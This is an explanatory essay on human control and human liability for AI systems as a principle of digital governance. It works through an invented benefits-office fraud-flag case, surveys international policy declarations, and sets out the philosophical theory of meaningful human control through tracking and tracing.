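# Human control and human liability for AI systems as a principle of digital governance

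## What the principle says and the terms it uses

Human control and human liability for AI systems is a principle of digital governance, the laws and policies by which governments steer digital technology. It holds that people must be able to direct and stop automated systems, and that a person or company must answer for the harm those systems cause. Governments and international bodies usually present it as part of human-centric digital transformation, the wider aim that digital change should serve people and respect their rights. EuroDIG's *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, a summary of sessions at the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, combines both requirements, saying that humans should ultimately "remain in command and be responsible for AI deployment and applications".

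An AI system here means software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some of these systems work with very little human involvement, and the law cannot make the software itself pay for a mistake. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) attributes many of the legal problems that AI raises partly to its lack of legal personality, the status that lets people and companies own things, owe money and appear in court. Only a person or an organisation can be made to pay, and it is often unclear which one, even in a simple case.

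### A benefits office and a wrong flag

Suppose a city benefits office buys a fraud-detection system from a software company. The system compares what claimants declare with payroll records and flags files that look suspicious. It flags a couple with two children because the payroll record still shows a job that one parent lost in the spring. A clerk opens the file, sees a red banner and a risk score, and clicks "approve". The office stops the payments. Seven weeks pass before anyone corrects the record, and by then the family has missed its rent and borrowed money at a high rate.

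The software company is the *provider*, the office is the *deployer*, the clerk is the *overseer* and the family is the *injured person*. The first two terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces their definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Public bodies can be deployers, but private individuals using AI for personal purposes are not. The overseer is not in the Act's list of definitions, and the role exists because of duties on the provider and deployer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that for high-risk systems the Act requires providers to design for human oversight and deployers to assign it to people with the necessary skills. Constantino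 argues in *Accountable AI* that compliance by only one of the two would defeat the purpose.

The provider had the earliest chance to prevent the harm. It could have tested the system on out-of-date payroll records, or built it to pass any file with conflicting records to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends this for welfare systems. The office had several chances, when it chose the product, when it set the clerk's workload, and when it decided to stop payments before asking questions. The clerk had the last chance and probably the worst one, because the score came without reasons and sixty more files were waiting. The family could have produced a dismissal letter if anyone had asked for one.

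Who could a court order to pay is a separate matter, and the answers come out in a different order. The office is the obvious target, since it took the decision and has a budget. Matthew Lavy, a barrister who led the drafting of a 2026 legal statement on AI harms for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose". The provider has a contract with the office but none with the family, so the family would need the other source of liability that the law firm Mills & Reeve draws from the statement, liability that the law imposes whether or not a party has agreed to it. Behind the provider may stand yet another company, whose general-purpose model the provider built on. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that such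 developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. (The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones.)

The clerk could in principle be sued for carelessness, but employers are usually legally liable for what their employees do at work, and a clerk has little money to pay damages. If every claim fails, the family bears the loss. Restoring the missed benefits would not cover the interest on the loan or the cost of losing a home.

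The case also suggests why policymakers pair control with liability. If the office had full control but no liability, it could switch the system off at any time but would lose nothing by leaving it on. With liability but no control, this family would get its money, but the office couldn't stop the same outdated record from harming another family.

### Control, oversight, responsibility, accountability, liability

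People use these five words almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about AI policy comes from that.

*Control* is the power to change what a system does, or whether its output takes effect. *Oversight*, as the EDPS defines it, is a job in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the activity must be deliberate and done by people whom an organisation has appointed and trained for it. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On either definition, genuine oversight includes some control, but organisations nonetheless assign people to oversee systems without giving them that power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received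 lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Gaube and colleagues regard this kind of arrangement, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm, as the most serious failure of oversight.

*Moral responsibility* here means that someone can fairly be blamed or praised. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives the standard definition, a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a parliament or an auditor. The duty to explain comes before any verdict about blame, and Baum and colleagues develop this point under the name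 "answerability". Someone who must answer may offer a justification (nothing was wrong) or an excuse (something was wrong, but blame would be unfair). The clerk might justify the click by showing that the rules required suspension on the records available, or excuse it by admitting the mistake and pointing to the sixty files. Either reply, if sound, fulfils the duty to answer, and the clerk is not blamed.

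*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD uses the word more broadly, to mean any adverse legal implication of what a person or organisation does or fails to do. It also says that "responsibility" can refer simply to a causal link. The narrower sense of liability is more useful for the family, because a fine paid to the state would not help them pay their rent.

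Any one of the five can be present without the other four, at least at a given moment. The examples below come from the same invented office.

| What the person or company has | How it comes to stand alone |
|---|---|
| Control | An engineer at the software company can change the risk threshold remotely. Watching the results is someone else's job, no forum asks the engineer for reasons, and no change has hurt anyone yet. |
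| Oversight (in the weak sense of watching) | A volunteer panel reads the monthly error figures. It reads them carefully, reports to nobody and can change nothing. |
| Moral responsibility | A former clerk once approved a flag that the clerk knew to be false, then left. Nobody is investigating, and the deadline for a legal claim has passed. |
| Accountability | An official from another department must explain the family's case to the city council while the director is ill. The official had no part in it and owes the family nothing. |
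| Liability | A company merges with the provider after the loss, closes the product down and inherits its debts. It settles the family's claim without explaining anything. |

The former clerk's row depends on timing, because the clerk has no control now but did when clicking. Whether anyone can be to blame for something they could not control at the time is a much harder question. It lies behind the worry about a responsibility gap, which is a harm that someone seemingly ought to be responsible for but nobody fairly can be.

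### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the overseer's position in terms of a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to at least three fields: aviation, where a user must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model. These different uses make the phrase vague. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining it by what would happen if the person did nothing.

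A person is *in the loop* if nothing happens until they act. The clerk is in the loop because the payments continue until the clerk clicks. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. A person is *on the loop*, and works as a switch, if the system would go ahead without them but they could still prevent or change the result. The office could move the clerk there by changing one setting so that payments stop automatically after 48 hours unless a clerk objects. The screen might look the same, but if the clerk were on sick leave, the family's payments would continue under the first setting and could stop under the second.

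A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts without their approval and they have no real chance to intervene before the result takes effect. If the office cut off payments as soon as a flag appeared, and no one read the file until an appeal, every clerk would be out of the loop. A system can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could correct it, though a driver who can adjust the braking settings beforehand still has some influence. European Commission guidelines on trustworthy AI add the position of the human in command, who decides whether and how to use the system, as the director does in the benefits office.

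A person's position relative to the loop depends on the decision in question. The clerk is in the loop for stopping payments but out of it for choosing which files to flag, so the clerk never sees the fraud that the system missed. Timing also matters. An auditor who reviews last month's flags can improve next month's, but does nothing for this family.

The other, more important caution is that a person can be in the loop, and so part of what causes a decision, without thinking about it. In Baum and Laux's view, someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgement is not an overseer, and a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. For example, from 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, the EDPS reports,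 frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

### Three kinds of liability and two links

The law can make someone pay for harm in several ways. *Fault-based liability* would require the family to show that the defendant was careless or acted wrongly. *Strict liability* makes the defendant pay for the kinds of harm the rule covers, however careful it was. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and certain other suppliers pay for harm caused by a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness. Whether the fraud-detection system counts as a product depends on the country. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the UK's strict regime does not apply to pure software, whereas the EU's revised directive covers standalone software, according to the law firm Freshfields.

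Two claims connect control to liability, and most of the case for treating them as one principle depends on these claims.

One reason to tie liability to control is fairness. It seems wrong to make people pay for an outcome they had no real influence over, which counts strongly against making the clerk pay. This would also rule out strict liability only if "control" meant control at the moment of harm. Baum and colleagues argue that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough to make someone answerable, even if the particular harm was unforeseeable and nobody was at fault. The office had that opportunity when it bought the system and wrote the procedure. But their argument concerns the duty to explain, and they expressly leave open who must compensate. Extending it to compensation requires a further argument, because owing the family an explanation is a much lighter burden than owing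 it the rent.

The other claim is that liability gives companies and public bodies a reason to keep control. This incentive can fail if too few wronged people claim successfully, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a phone call before each suspension costs the office €20 and catches every error, one flag in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong suspension costs a family €5,000. The average harm is then €50 per flag, so an office that always pays for the harm will make the calls. But if only one wronged family in four claims successfully, the office expects to pay €12.50 per flag, and skipping the calls becomes cheaper. The two policies cost the office the same when two wronged families in five succeed.

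Liability can also encourage the wrong precaution. If a court asks only whether a human approved the decision, the office using the system has reason to keep a clerk at the screen but little reason to give the clerk the time or information to review the decision. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

Relying on both claims at once creates a further difficulty. An office with no real control can argue that making it pay would be unfair, but if it never pays, it has little financial reason to acquire control. Strict liability is one way to resolve this, because it makes the office pay even if it lacked control and leaves it to work out how to avoid paying again.

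## How policy documents define human-centric digital transformation

Most of the policy documents that governments cite on human-centric technology promise to put people first and call for some human oversight, but don't specify who pays for harm. Few policy documents choose between fault-based and strict liability. They also use "human-centric" in at least three different senses, so two governments can endorse the same sentence and act on it in quite different ways.

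### Three meanings of one phrase

"Human-centric" reform may refer to ease of use, respect for rights or human decision-making. In a benefits office, ease of use might mean a claims form that works on an old phone. Respect for rights might mean a fraud-detection system that does not discriminate against claimants or misuse their payroll records. Human decision-making might mean that a clerk, not software, decides whether to stop a family's payments. An office can easily achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, an easy-to-use app could tell a family in plain language that software has stopped its payments.

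Ease of use has long been a goal of European digital government. In the Tallinn Declaration of 2017, ministers committed themselves to "user-centric" public services. Three years later, ministers from all 27 EU countries signed the German Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Berlin Declaration on Digital Society and Value-Based Digital Government* (2020), which reconfirmed that commitment and put much more emphasis on values. The European Commission's *Report on the monitoring of the Berlin Declaration* (2023) describes the declaration as an attempt to take user-centricity a step further. For AI, the ministers used the term "human-centred" instead, meaning systems that are inclusive, help to solve social problems and do not reproduce harmful biases. This definition is mostly about respect for rights and has little to do with human decision-making.

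The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, also uses "human-centred" mainly to mean respecting rights. It lists "human-centred values" alongside the rule of law, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, starts from human dignity and human rights too, but treats human decision-making as a separate principle.

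Japan's government combined all three aims in a single principle. *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, by the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, states that AI must not infringe fundamental rights, that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it, and that everyone who deploys it should consider user-friendliness. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the document to March 2019, two months before the OECD adopted its own AI principles, so the broad reading of "human-centric" was already in use outside Europe by then.

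Two recent texts give human decision-making the most prominence. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), governments promise a "human-centric approach" to digital technologies "with effective human oversight", as if one implied the other. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, separates the two in its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025), which puts well-being and social benefit under "human-centered development" and human autonomy and oversight under another heading. This separation is useful because a government that has only improved its forms can less easily claim to keep people in charge.

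### What the texts ask of human control

The Japanese wording concerns whether and how to use AI. It calls for a human in command, and the director of the benefits office already meets that standard. The Council also worried that people would become over-dependent on AI, but the principle does not give the clerk more time or better access to the file.

The OECD asks for a "capacity for human agency and oversight", appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. In May 2024, its member governments extended the safeguards to cover misuse and uses the designers did not intend. They also added that it must be possible to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle does not specify who must be able to do this. Only the background note mentions "human interaction", so, read literally, the principle would allow another piece of software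 to override the system.

The Berlin Declaration gives human oversight little emphasis. It mentions "appropriate levels of human oversight, if necessary" in a clause on data governance, to ensure that the system works and decides correctly. An official who found the system accurate enough could conclude in good faith that no oversight was necessary. That conclusion would overlook the problem in the family's case, where the software correctly matched a payroll record that was out of date.

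UNESCO went further a year later. Where a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or the decision is a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". UNESCO also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI at all. People affected by a decision should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The family was given neither the reasons nor a chance to put their case to such a person. It is less clear whether the rule on final human determination would also have covered them. A bank transfer can restore seven weeks of benefits but not a lost tenancy, and the text does not specify which of these counts as the decision's impact.

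UNESCO allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, provided that the decision to do so remains a human one. This concession is sensible but large, because almost any automated system begins with someone choosing to install it.

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government-appointed expert committee issued in September 2021, give people the right to decline an AI service, to leave an interaction with it and to halt the system. They also require that AI always remain under human control. The right to decline is more useful to a shopper than to a benefits claimant, who can't take the claim to another office.

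The Global Digital Compact spreads oversight across the whole life of a technology, from before design through procurement to decommissioning. Including procurement matters because the benefits office's best chance to demand reasons alongside the scores came before it signed the contract. But that principle does not define "effective", and the negotiators had other concerns. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation, more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft passes unless somebody objects in time. Russia and several allies then proposed a last-minute amendment to the wider pact to which the Compact is an annex. The amendment concerned UN interference in states' own affairs.

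The Digital Cooperation Organization uses the strictest language. It says humans "shall always be able to control and supersede AI decisions" and must be able to correct, suspend or shut down a faulty system. It also asks for clear thresholds at which a person steps in, and for designs that counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These measures address the clerk's difficulty far more directly than anything in the Berlin text. Taken literally, though, "always" would rule out automatic emergency braking, which few people would want. The principle probably makes more sense as a demand for control over the system's general behaviour, which the organisation also mentions, than as a veto over each output.

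### A close reading of the European Declaration

Of the policy documents, the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* ties AI most directly to digital transformation. According to the Council of the European Union's *European declaration on digital rights and principles*, the Commission proposed the text in January 2022, negotiators finished in November, and the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council signed it on 15 December.

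Its passage on algorithms and AI is in the chapter "Freedom of choice". It states that AI should serve "as a tool for people" and that everyone should be able to benefit from it by making informed choices, while being protected against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The passage works quite well for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but poorly for the family, because they never chose the fraud-detection system and may not have known it existed.

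In one of the six commitments that follow, the signatories undertake to ensure that algorithmic systems "enable human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights". The scope is very wide, but "enable" requires only that supervision be possible. A system with a working pause button would satisfy the commitment even if nobody was assigned to oversee it.

The same signatories use stronger wording in the chapter on solidarity and inclusion. Under working conditions, they commit to ensuring that human oversight "is guaranteed in important decisions affecting workers". If the benefits office used AI to decide which clerks to dismiss, the clerks would be promised human oversight, while the family whose income the office stopped would be promised only that oversight was possible. This difference follows from the wording, though the signatories may not have intended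 it.

Another commitment is that AI should not pre-empt people's choices, "for example regarding health, education, employment, and their private life". The examples do not include social benefits, though the list is open-ended.

The Declaration's signatories promise safeguards and "appropriate action" to keep AI safe at all times, but they do not identify anyone who must compensate a person when the safeguards fail. The preamble mentions effective remedies, and another chapter promises to hold accountable those who undermine security online. That promise would cover a hacker who broke into a benefits office. The office itself would come under a general commitment to "responsible and diligent action by all actors, public and private".

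None of this creates a legal claim. Under the tenth paragraph of its preamble, the Declaration has "a declaratory nature" and does not affect "the content of legal rules or their application". The family's lawyer could quote it to a judge, but would need some other law to win. The Declaration does create a political commitment by the EU and its member states, a duty on the Commission to report on progress, and a "reference point" for businesses.

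### Who answers for harm

The other texts differ a good deal on this, but none of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who answers for harm | Main audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's principles (2019) | The "appropriate stakeholders" in development, delivery and use, depending on the problem | Lawmakers and public bodies, then developers and operators | Statement of principles |
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Everyone active in an AI system's life is accountable according to role; no rule on compensation | Those actors, and governments that adhere | Political commitment |
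| Berlin Declaration (2020) | No party, though it asks for safeguards to remedy unlawful discrimination | EU countries' public sectors | Political commitment, with actions due by the end of 2024 |
| UNESCO (2021) | People and organisations according to role, never the AI system | Member states, then everyone involved with AI | Voluntary |
| China's norms (2021) | Human beings, as the ultimately responsible party | Those who manage, develop, supply or use AI | Ethical guidance |
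| European Declaration (2022) | No party | EU institutions and member states | Declaratory |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | No party in its principle on AI, which only calls for an "accountable" approach | UN member states | Political commitment |
| Digital Cooperation Organization (2025) | People, teams or organisations that each developer and deployer must identify; no rule on compensation | Member governments, developers and deployers | Guidance |

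The Berlin Declaration, the European Declaration, the OECD principles, the Digital Cooperation Organization's principles and the Compact's principle on AI therefore all provide for human control but not for liability in the sense of compensation. Most of them offer accountability instead, though its content varies. The OECD principles call for records of data and decisions good enough to let people analyse an output and answer an inquiry. In the Berlin Declaration, the ministers promise to foster "transparency and accountability", and give the example of telling people when a public service uses automated decisions. This would have let the family know what had happened to them but done little else for them.

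UNESCO is the clear exception. It says "ethical responsibility and liability" for any decision based on an AI system should always be attributable to those involved, according to their role. Governments should make sure harm is investigated and redressed, and should introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary. UNESCO also says they should not give AI systems legal personality, which means neither the office nor the software company could tell the family that the software was responsible. It adds that liability regimes need transparency to work. A family that can't find out why the system flagged it will have trouble proving that anyone was careless.

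Even so, the wording does not settle who is liable. UNESCO counts end-users among the people involved with AI, along with programmers and companies, so the clerk is arguably on the list with the office and the provider. The phrase "according to their role" leaves unclear how liability is divided among them. Japan's "appropriate stakeholders" is even less helpful, because the parties would be arguing about which stakeholder is appropriate. The Digital Cooperation Organization's demand that organisations identify responsible people in advance would at least give the family a name, but if the office fills in the form carelessly, it will name the clerk.

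An earlier survey, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), found a related pattern. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared several dozen sets of principles from governments, companies, advocacy groups and others, and recorded the themes in each. Accountability appeared in nearly all of them and human control in a smaller majority. But the accountability theme was very broad. It covered audits and impact assessments as well as legal liability, so a document could count towards it without mentioning compensation. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that drafters in the 2010s cared more about who is answerable for a decision than about who makes it. The survey also predates most of the texts above and is now mainly of historical interest.

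It is less clear why governments leave liability out. One plausible reason is that compensation rules move money between identifiable parties, so dozens of governments may be unable to agree on them in a shared text. The EU also had separate liability legislation in progress when its presidents signed the Declaration, so leaving liability out of that text does not necessarily show indifference.

### Whether the phrase delivers anything

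In *Human-centricity in AI governance*, Sigfrids and colleagues argue that policymakers use "human-centred AI" to suggest technology that governments steer towards human flourishing and the common good, but don't give the phrase enough content to achieve those aims. Much of their argument is based on the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, which define the human-centric approach largely through respect for fundamental rights.

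Human-centred design was developed around the person using a screen. Sigfrids and colleagues argue that policymakers borrowed it without adapting it to governing, and so treat citizens as users. A usability test in the benefits office would check whether clerks understood the red banner, but not whether the city should score its claimants or what happens to public services that depend on one software company. The criticism is fair to the older European language about user-centric services, but less fair to UNESCO, which wants public authorities to consider first whether AI is appropriate at all, and to prohibit uses that would violate their human rights obligations.

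They also object that rights are a minimum, and that respecting someone's rights is necessary but does not amount to helping that person flourish. This is true, but it is the least persuasive part of the argument where control and liability are concerned. The family did not get even the minimum, and an enforceable right to a phone call before the suspension would have helped them more than any richer account of human flourishing.

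The charge of vagueness is more damaging. Without an agreed definition, Sigfrids and colleagues write, the concept has little operational value, and organisations can cite ethical guidelines to legitimise what they were already doing (usually called "ethics washing"). Because "human-centric" has three meanings, a ministry asked who checks its algorithm can point to a form it has simplified.

They propose considering the perspectives of communities and society as well as the user's, and involving affected people early in decisions about AI. Claimants could have told the office that payroll records lag behind their actual circumstances. But participation would not by itself determine who is liable for problems that nobody raises during the consultation.

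Defenders of declarations can reply that this judges them by the wrong standard. A declaration gives later lawmakers a direction and a vocabulary, and the European Declaration is meant to guide policymakers, according to its own preamble. Good evidence supports the claim about vocabulary. The OECD revised its non-binding definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU AI Act, completed the following year, repeats most of that wording in binding law. The OECD principles had also been endorsed by 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, by the time of the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024).

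The evidence that the declarations shaped EU law, rather than the reverse, is weaker. In December 2020 the Berlin signatories asked the Commission to propose a risk-based law on AI, and the Commission did so in April 2021. But the signatories also cite the Commission's earlier White Paper on AI, so the work was already under way. The Commission proposed the AI Act nine months before it proposed the European Declaration, so the Declaration could have guided the later negotiations but not the original draft. The Commission describes the Declaration's principles as "grounded in EU legislation and policies". The EU also extended product liability to software, which neither declaration had asked for.

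The European Commission publishes annual monitoring of the Declaration alongside its *State of the Digital Decade* report, to show how far the EU and its members "stay on course" and to spread good examples. Good examples are a poor test of whether a safeguard has changed what governments do, since a country can supply one excellent project while most of its offices carry on as before. Even a complete record of new initiatives would not establish that the Declaration caused them.

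The Berlin Declaration came with a list of actions for member states to complete by 2024. *The Berlin Declaration in details*, published by Interoperable Europe, the EU's programme for connecting public services, sets out the actions on AI. Member states had to disclose when public services use automated decisions, ensure the quality of the data, share good practice, and exchange knowledge among officials. The list does not include human oversight, which was already weak in the Declaration itself.

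Results were mixed even by the Declaration's own standards. Digital Watch's *EU member states step up efforts in value-based and interoperable digital government* summarises the second progress report, from July 2023. Governments were doing well at teaching digital skills and introducing innovative technologies into public services, but had more to do on social participation, inclusion, trust and security. These findings cover digital government as a whole, so they don't show whether oversight of AI improved or worsened. A country could have completed all three AI actions on time and still left the clerk without the reasons for a score or enough time to review it.

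## What makes human control meaningful

Policy documents call for "effective" or "appropriate" oversight but rarely specify how much control a person needs. The most developed answer comes from arguments about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in its 2013 work on these weapons. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes.

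### Why pressing a button is not enough

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the worries behind the phrase "meaningful human control". Critics doubted that near-future robots could tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Some, including the Holy See, thought it wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however accurate it was. Others feared that it might be impossible to hold any soldier responsible for an unlawful killing by a robot. The NGO Article 36 responded with the principle that people, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them.

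Putting a person in the loop does not by itself make human control meaningful. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence researchers, gave the example of someone whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That person is in the loop, but whatever switches on the light determines which targets are hit.

A person in this position may be able to affect one link in the chain of events but not the morally more important ones, such as the choice of targets. They may have too little information, or no option except to press or not. Even someone with real influence may be unable to respond properly under pressure, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

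Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give a legal reason to care about the quality of control. Strict liability and some other duties to compensate require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so prosecuting the person at the button would be unfair and would probably fail. Punishing the clerk in the benefits office would therefore require proving much more than making the city pay compensation would.

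### Guidance control

The phrase attracted wide support, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules from it without a detailed theory of its meaning. They took one from the philosophy of free will, using a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be morally responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, including events in the brain. Their view is useful here because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power that would disappear as soon as a machine took over part of a task.

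Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action, called the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that a person acting through it would recognise strong reasons for acting or holding back, and would act on them in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but be unable to act on that reason. The test is how the person's actual mechanism would respond if the reasons were different. The person need not have been able to bring those other circumstances about.

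The mechanism must also be the person's own. People take ownership of it when they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react with blame or praise. Brainwashing and psychological manipulation prevent this ownership. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter still meets the condition and can't blame the coin, because they chose a method they knew to be random.

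Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act, much as some philosophers of mind count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. The rest of their account depends on this extension, which is plausible for a tool its user knows well but less so for software that another company wrote and keeps updating.

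### Tracking

The *tracking* condition, which is based on responsiveness to reasons, says that a system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "System" here includes the software, the people and the screens they use.

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it varies with the fact it is about. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, but Federer went on to win this year's as well. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but on Nozick's view it is not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

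Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask the same of a machine. If a commander uses a method M to find out whether children are present at a target, two conditionals must be true:

- If there were no children at the target, M would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, M would report them.

Both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers is not enough to establish them. In one experiment, an image classifier was good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. The benefits office's fraud-detection system has a similar defect, because it responds to a payroll record rather than to whether a parent still has a job. Systems that work with probabilities can still satisfy the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable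 they must be for their purpose.

Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to what people have moral reason to do about them. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the weapon's behaviour would then have to change too.

The definition requires only that the reasons belong to human beings and doesn't specify which people. A car that prevents its driver from speeding could therefore still be under meaningful human control, because it would be responding to the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. A system under meaningful human control could also do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon counts as being under meaningful human control because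 it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it, and the commander is clearly to blame for the attack, which is a deliberate crime.

### Tracing

The ownership condition becomes *tracing*, which philosophers often illustrate with drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead.

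For a machine, tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept that role but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, because each group has only part of the necessary understanding.

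They also apply tracing to aviation. Pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should therefore check beforehand that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to, and one who neglects this can be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. The software company in the benefits case neglected this duty when it supplied scores without reasons.

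The main purpose of tracing is to make sure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to find someone to blame afterwards. This is a heavy demand. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon: its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how closely people need to supervise it, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure that requires the general to weigh all this does not ensure that the general is capable of doing so.

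Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that nobody needs to be present at the last moment, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need. They also thought that the robots of 2018 could not satisfy the tracking condition on a real battlefield. That judgement may become outdated, but their argument about commanders does not depend on it.

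### Whose reasons count, and which kind

If a system can respond to its user, its designers or the legislature, someone has to choose among them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, start from a model in traffic psychology that divides driving into planning a journey, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On that model, people might count as controlling a car merely because it goes where they told it to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this too weak, since such people may not understand or influence how the car gets there.

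The proposed "proximity scale" orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. The intention to brake is very close, the plan to get home is further away, and traffic laws and social values are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and work through the closer ones. Only the order matters, not the delay. A Mars rover responds to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes later, but that command is still the closest reason.

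Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Tesla pointed out that the car had repeatedly warned the driver to take the wheel. They reply that the car responded well to the driver's close reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked in time, but badly to his more distant reason, to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and because it also did not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene, it never tried an alternative such as slowing gradually and stopping in the emergency lane. This analysis seems right, and it gives engineers something specific to build.

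The scale does not determine whose reasons should prevail when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make moral choices and that people will disagree about those choices.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds the word "reason" ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility it is based on does. Addicts, for example, act on powerful motives, and if they lack control, it is because they can't respond to the good reasons they have to stop.

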